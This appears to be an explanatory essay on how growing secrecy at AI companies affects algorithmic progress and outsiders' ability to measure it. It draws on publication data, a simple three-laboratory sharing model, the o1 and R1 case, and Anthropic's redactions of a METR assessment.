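DeepSeek described V3's training in enough detail for outsiders to check its reported costs. The leading American companies once published about as much and have largely stopped. Secrecy could slow the search for better algorithms, because rivals repeat each other's work and fewer people build on each discovery. It also makes progress harder for outsiders to measure, even if the pace doesn't slow.

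### What companies stopped disclosing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mix of training text. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, design, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google published the size of its PaLM model in 2022 but not that of PaLM 2 a year later. Semafor reported in early 2024 that leading AI companies were telling staff to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Those companies had earlier attracted academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

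Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of the largest systems. Published parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion, possibly only because companies don't report their larger models. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, no points for basic information about their models. DeepSeek and Meta release their models' weights, but Stanford (2025) still describes both as quite opaque.

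The change in the number of papers is less clear. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers 2014 to 2024, found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found a decline in industry-funded conference papers after 2020 and suggests that companies moved to preprints, which are cheaper and faster. But preprint counts in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) show no such move. Papers with only industry authors made up 5.8% of AI preprints in both 2021 (729 of 12,520) and 2024 (1,902 of 33,061). About three in ten preprints had authors of unknown affiliation, so the counts could miss a modest shift.

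AI start-ups publish few research papers. A July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team, not yet peer-reviewed, examined 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of them had never led a paper, and that the whole group led only 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025. A news story from the journal Science, reprinted by the blog Roughly Daily, gives the group's total since 1998 as 2,077 papers. If both counts use the same definition, nearly half of those papers appeared in 2025. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work.

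Paper counts can't show whether companies withhold their most valuable methods. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. A company can publish such work without revealing how it trains its models.

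### An example with three laboratories

Suppose three equal laboratories each find three improvements a year, and each improvement cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2. A laboratory working alone gains 1.2³, or about 1.7x a year. The value of sharing depends on how much the laboratories' discoveries overlap. If all three find one improvement in common and each finds two of its own, there are seven different improvements, and sharing them would give each laboratory a gain of 1.2⁷, or about 3.6x a year.

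| Improvements that all three find | Different improvements in total | Yearly gain in secret | Yearly gain with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.7x | 5.2x |
| 1 | 7 | 1.7x | 3.6x |
| 2 | 5 | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7x | 1.7x |

If laboratories all find the same improvements, sharing finished results adds nothing. But two thirds of the research effort then repeats somebody else's work, so laboratories that shared early could divide up the search and look for other improvements. Their gain would depend on how hard these other improvements were to find.

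The table probably overstates the benefit of sharing because it assumes that gains from separate improvements multiply, when they often overlap. For example, two laboratories can find different solutions to the same problem and gain little from swapping them.

Suppose instead that secrets in this example leak to rivals after a year, and that the laboratories' discoveries don't overlap. Every laboratory then adds nine improvements a year, its own three plus the six its rivals found the year before, which is the same rate as with immediate sharing. But it always lacks its rivals' latest six improvements, so it stays 1.2⁶, or about 3 times, less efficient than it would be with sharing. With a six-month delay, the gap is 1.7x. Secrecy that only delays the spread of ideas therefore lowers the level of efficiency but not its long-run growth rate, unless the delay also discourages researchers from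 building on those ideas.

### How long secrets last

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it didn't publish the method. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. In January 2025, four months after o1's preview, it released R1 with a paper explaining its method. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

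The secret probably lasted longer than four months. Press reports of an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning date from November 2023, 14 months before R1. DeepSeek had also published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in early 2024, so it already had relevant experience when o1 appeared. OpenAI also helped its rivals by releasing o1, because they then knew that the approach worked.

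OpenAI's announcement alone had left outsiders to guess at the method, but R1's publication let much smaller groups work on it. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent about $30 to reproduce a simple form of the effect in a small model playing a number game.

Secrets in other industries last about as long. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for a 1985 paper and found that rivals usually learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. AI researchers can easily carry ideas between companies, partly because California, where most leading American labs are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. In 2025 Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers, including some who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

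Even a short restriction can reduce follow-on research, though. The economist Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced first. Celera charged for access to the data and restricted its use until the public Human Genome Project sequenced the same genes, by 2003 at the latest. Williams found 20% to 30% less later research and product development on those genes than on genes the public project sequenced first. An AI company's rivals can't buy its training methods the way Celera's customers could buy its data, but they can often rediscover a method as a by-product of their own work.

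### Incentives and open research

Companies might do less research if they had to share it. In the Science story, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says that AI companies gain little from disclosing advances, unlike drug companies, which can protect published discoveries with patents. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla doubts that anybody pays to use it. A 1.2x efficiency improvement would save a company about $170 million on a $1 billion training budget. If every rival got the improvement at the same time, competition would pass much of that saving on to customers, and the company would have less reason to fund the research. Secrecy may therefore raise research spending while lowering what the field gains from each dollar, and nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI.

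Open research partly makes up for company secrecy. The preprint by Ioannidis's team found that Chinese start-ups consistently published more than American ones. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) describes a surge of openness in 2026 and a narrowing performance gap, though the organisation exists to promote open software. The Information (2026) reports that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, is urging academics to publish more open research because the leading companies publish less. But academics can't test methods they haven't seen. Barnett's study of the compute behind pretraining innovations, for example, drew on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their methods. Such studies may miss whatever the most secretive companies now do differently.

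The research equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If secrecy suddenly and permanently wasted half of all research input, with λ at 1, *r* at 1.07 and input still growing 2.4x a year, progress would drop from 2.5x a year to 1.6x. It would recover to 1.9x after one year and 2.2x after two, because researchers would have used up fewer of the easy improvements. Efficiency would end up about 2.1 times lower than otherwise, a loss of roughly ten months of progress. If most of the move to secrecy happened in 2023 and 2024, much of the slowdown has probably already happened. The slowdown would last only if secrecy kept increasing, or if it reduced λ by making each additional researcher more likely to repeat work done elsewhere.

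### The case for guarding secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories should protect their algorithmic secrets much better, above all from China. He estimated that efficiency was improving about 3x a year, with further gains from other methods, so several years of secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He was writing about the American lead rather than the speed of the whole field, but his argument implies that secrecy slows anyone without access to the secrets.

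If algorithms improve 3x a year, a 10x advantage takes about two years to build and a 100x advantage takes about four. DeepSeek's estimated lag of six months in early 2025 amounted to only about a 3x disadvantage, even if algorithms were improving 10x a year. The short lag is compatible with Aschenbrenner's view, since he thought the laboratories were guarding their secrets badly and expected them to leak. It suggests that ordinary commercial secrecy gives a lead of months, and that a lead of years would require much stricter security or a discovery that rivals found hard to repeat.

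### Anthropic's redactions

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic illustrates the conflict between protecting methods and informing the public. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, according to ETV Bharat, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

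Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, called the details commercially sensitive. He also argued that disclosure would help other companies go faster and so worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Critics object that the public has to take the conclusion on trust. Brinsa complains that readers got "the verdict without the evidence" and notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it. Some distrust is reasonable, because METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February risk report had already relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey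 that it only summarised. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the claimed productivity gain nearly the only direct public evidence of acceleration, and objects that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey behind it.

Anthropic's reason is stronger for withholding a training method, which would plainly help a competitor, than for withholding a growth rate or a spending total, which would help less. Still, o1 showed that rivals can benefit just from learning that something works. By that standard, METR's published conclusion that AI assistance has probably caused most of a near-doubling in pace already gave competitors a useful signal.

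Confidential review can let more people check the evidence without handing it to rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic has also agreed to new terms for six METR employees who now have access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can't veto their findings on risk and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Model architecture remains off limits. These terms are better than the ones behind the November assessment, but their value depends on how narrowly Anthropic interprets them.

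### What outsiders can no longer measure

Forecasters who rely on released models may also misjudge the pace of progress. Brinsa reports that one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day each model became available to most Anthropic staff, which outsiders normally never learn. If a company always releases its models three months after it starts using them, the public trend lags by three months but has the right slope. If the delay grows from three months to six over a year, that year's releases cover only nine months of internal progress, so the public trend is a quarter too slow and a true doubling of pace would look like a 1.5x speedup.

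The lack of data on research input is just as serious a problem for longer forecasts. Estimates of *r* vary several-fold depending on how input is measured, and companies could narrow the range by publishing what they spend each year on researchers, experiments and AI agents. These totals would not reveal any training methods, but competitors would learn where the money was going.
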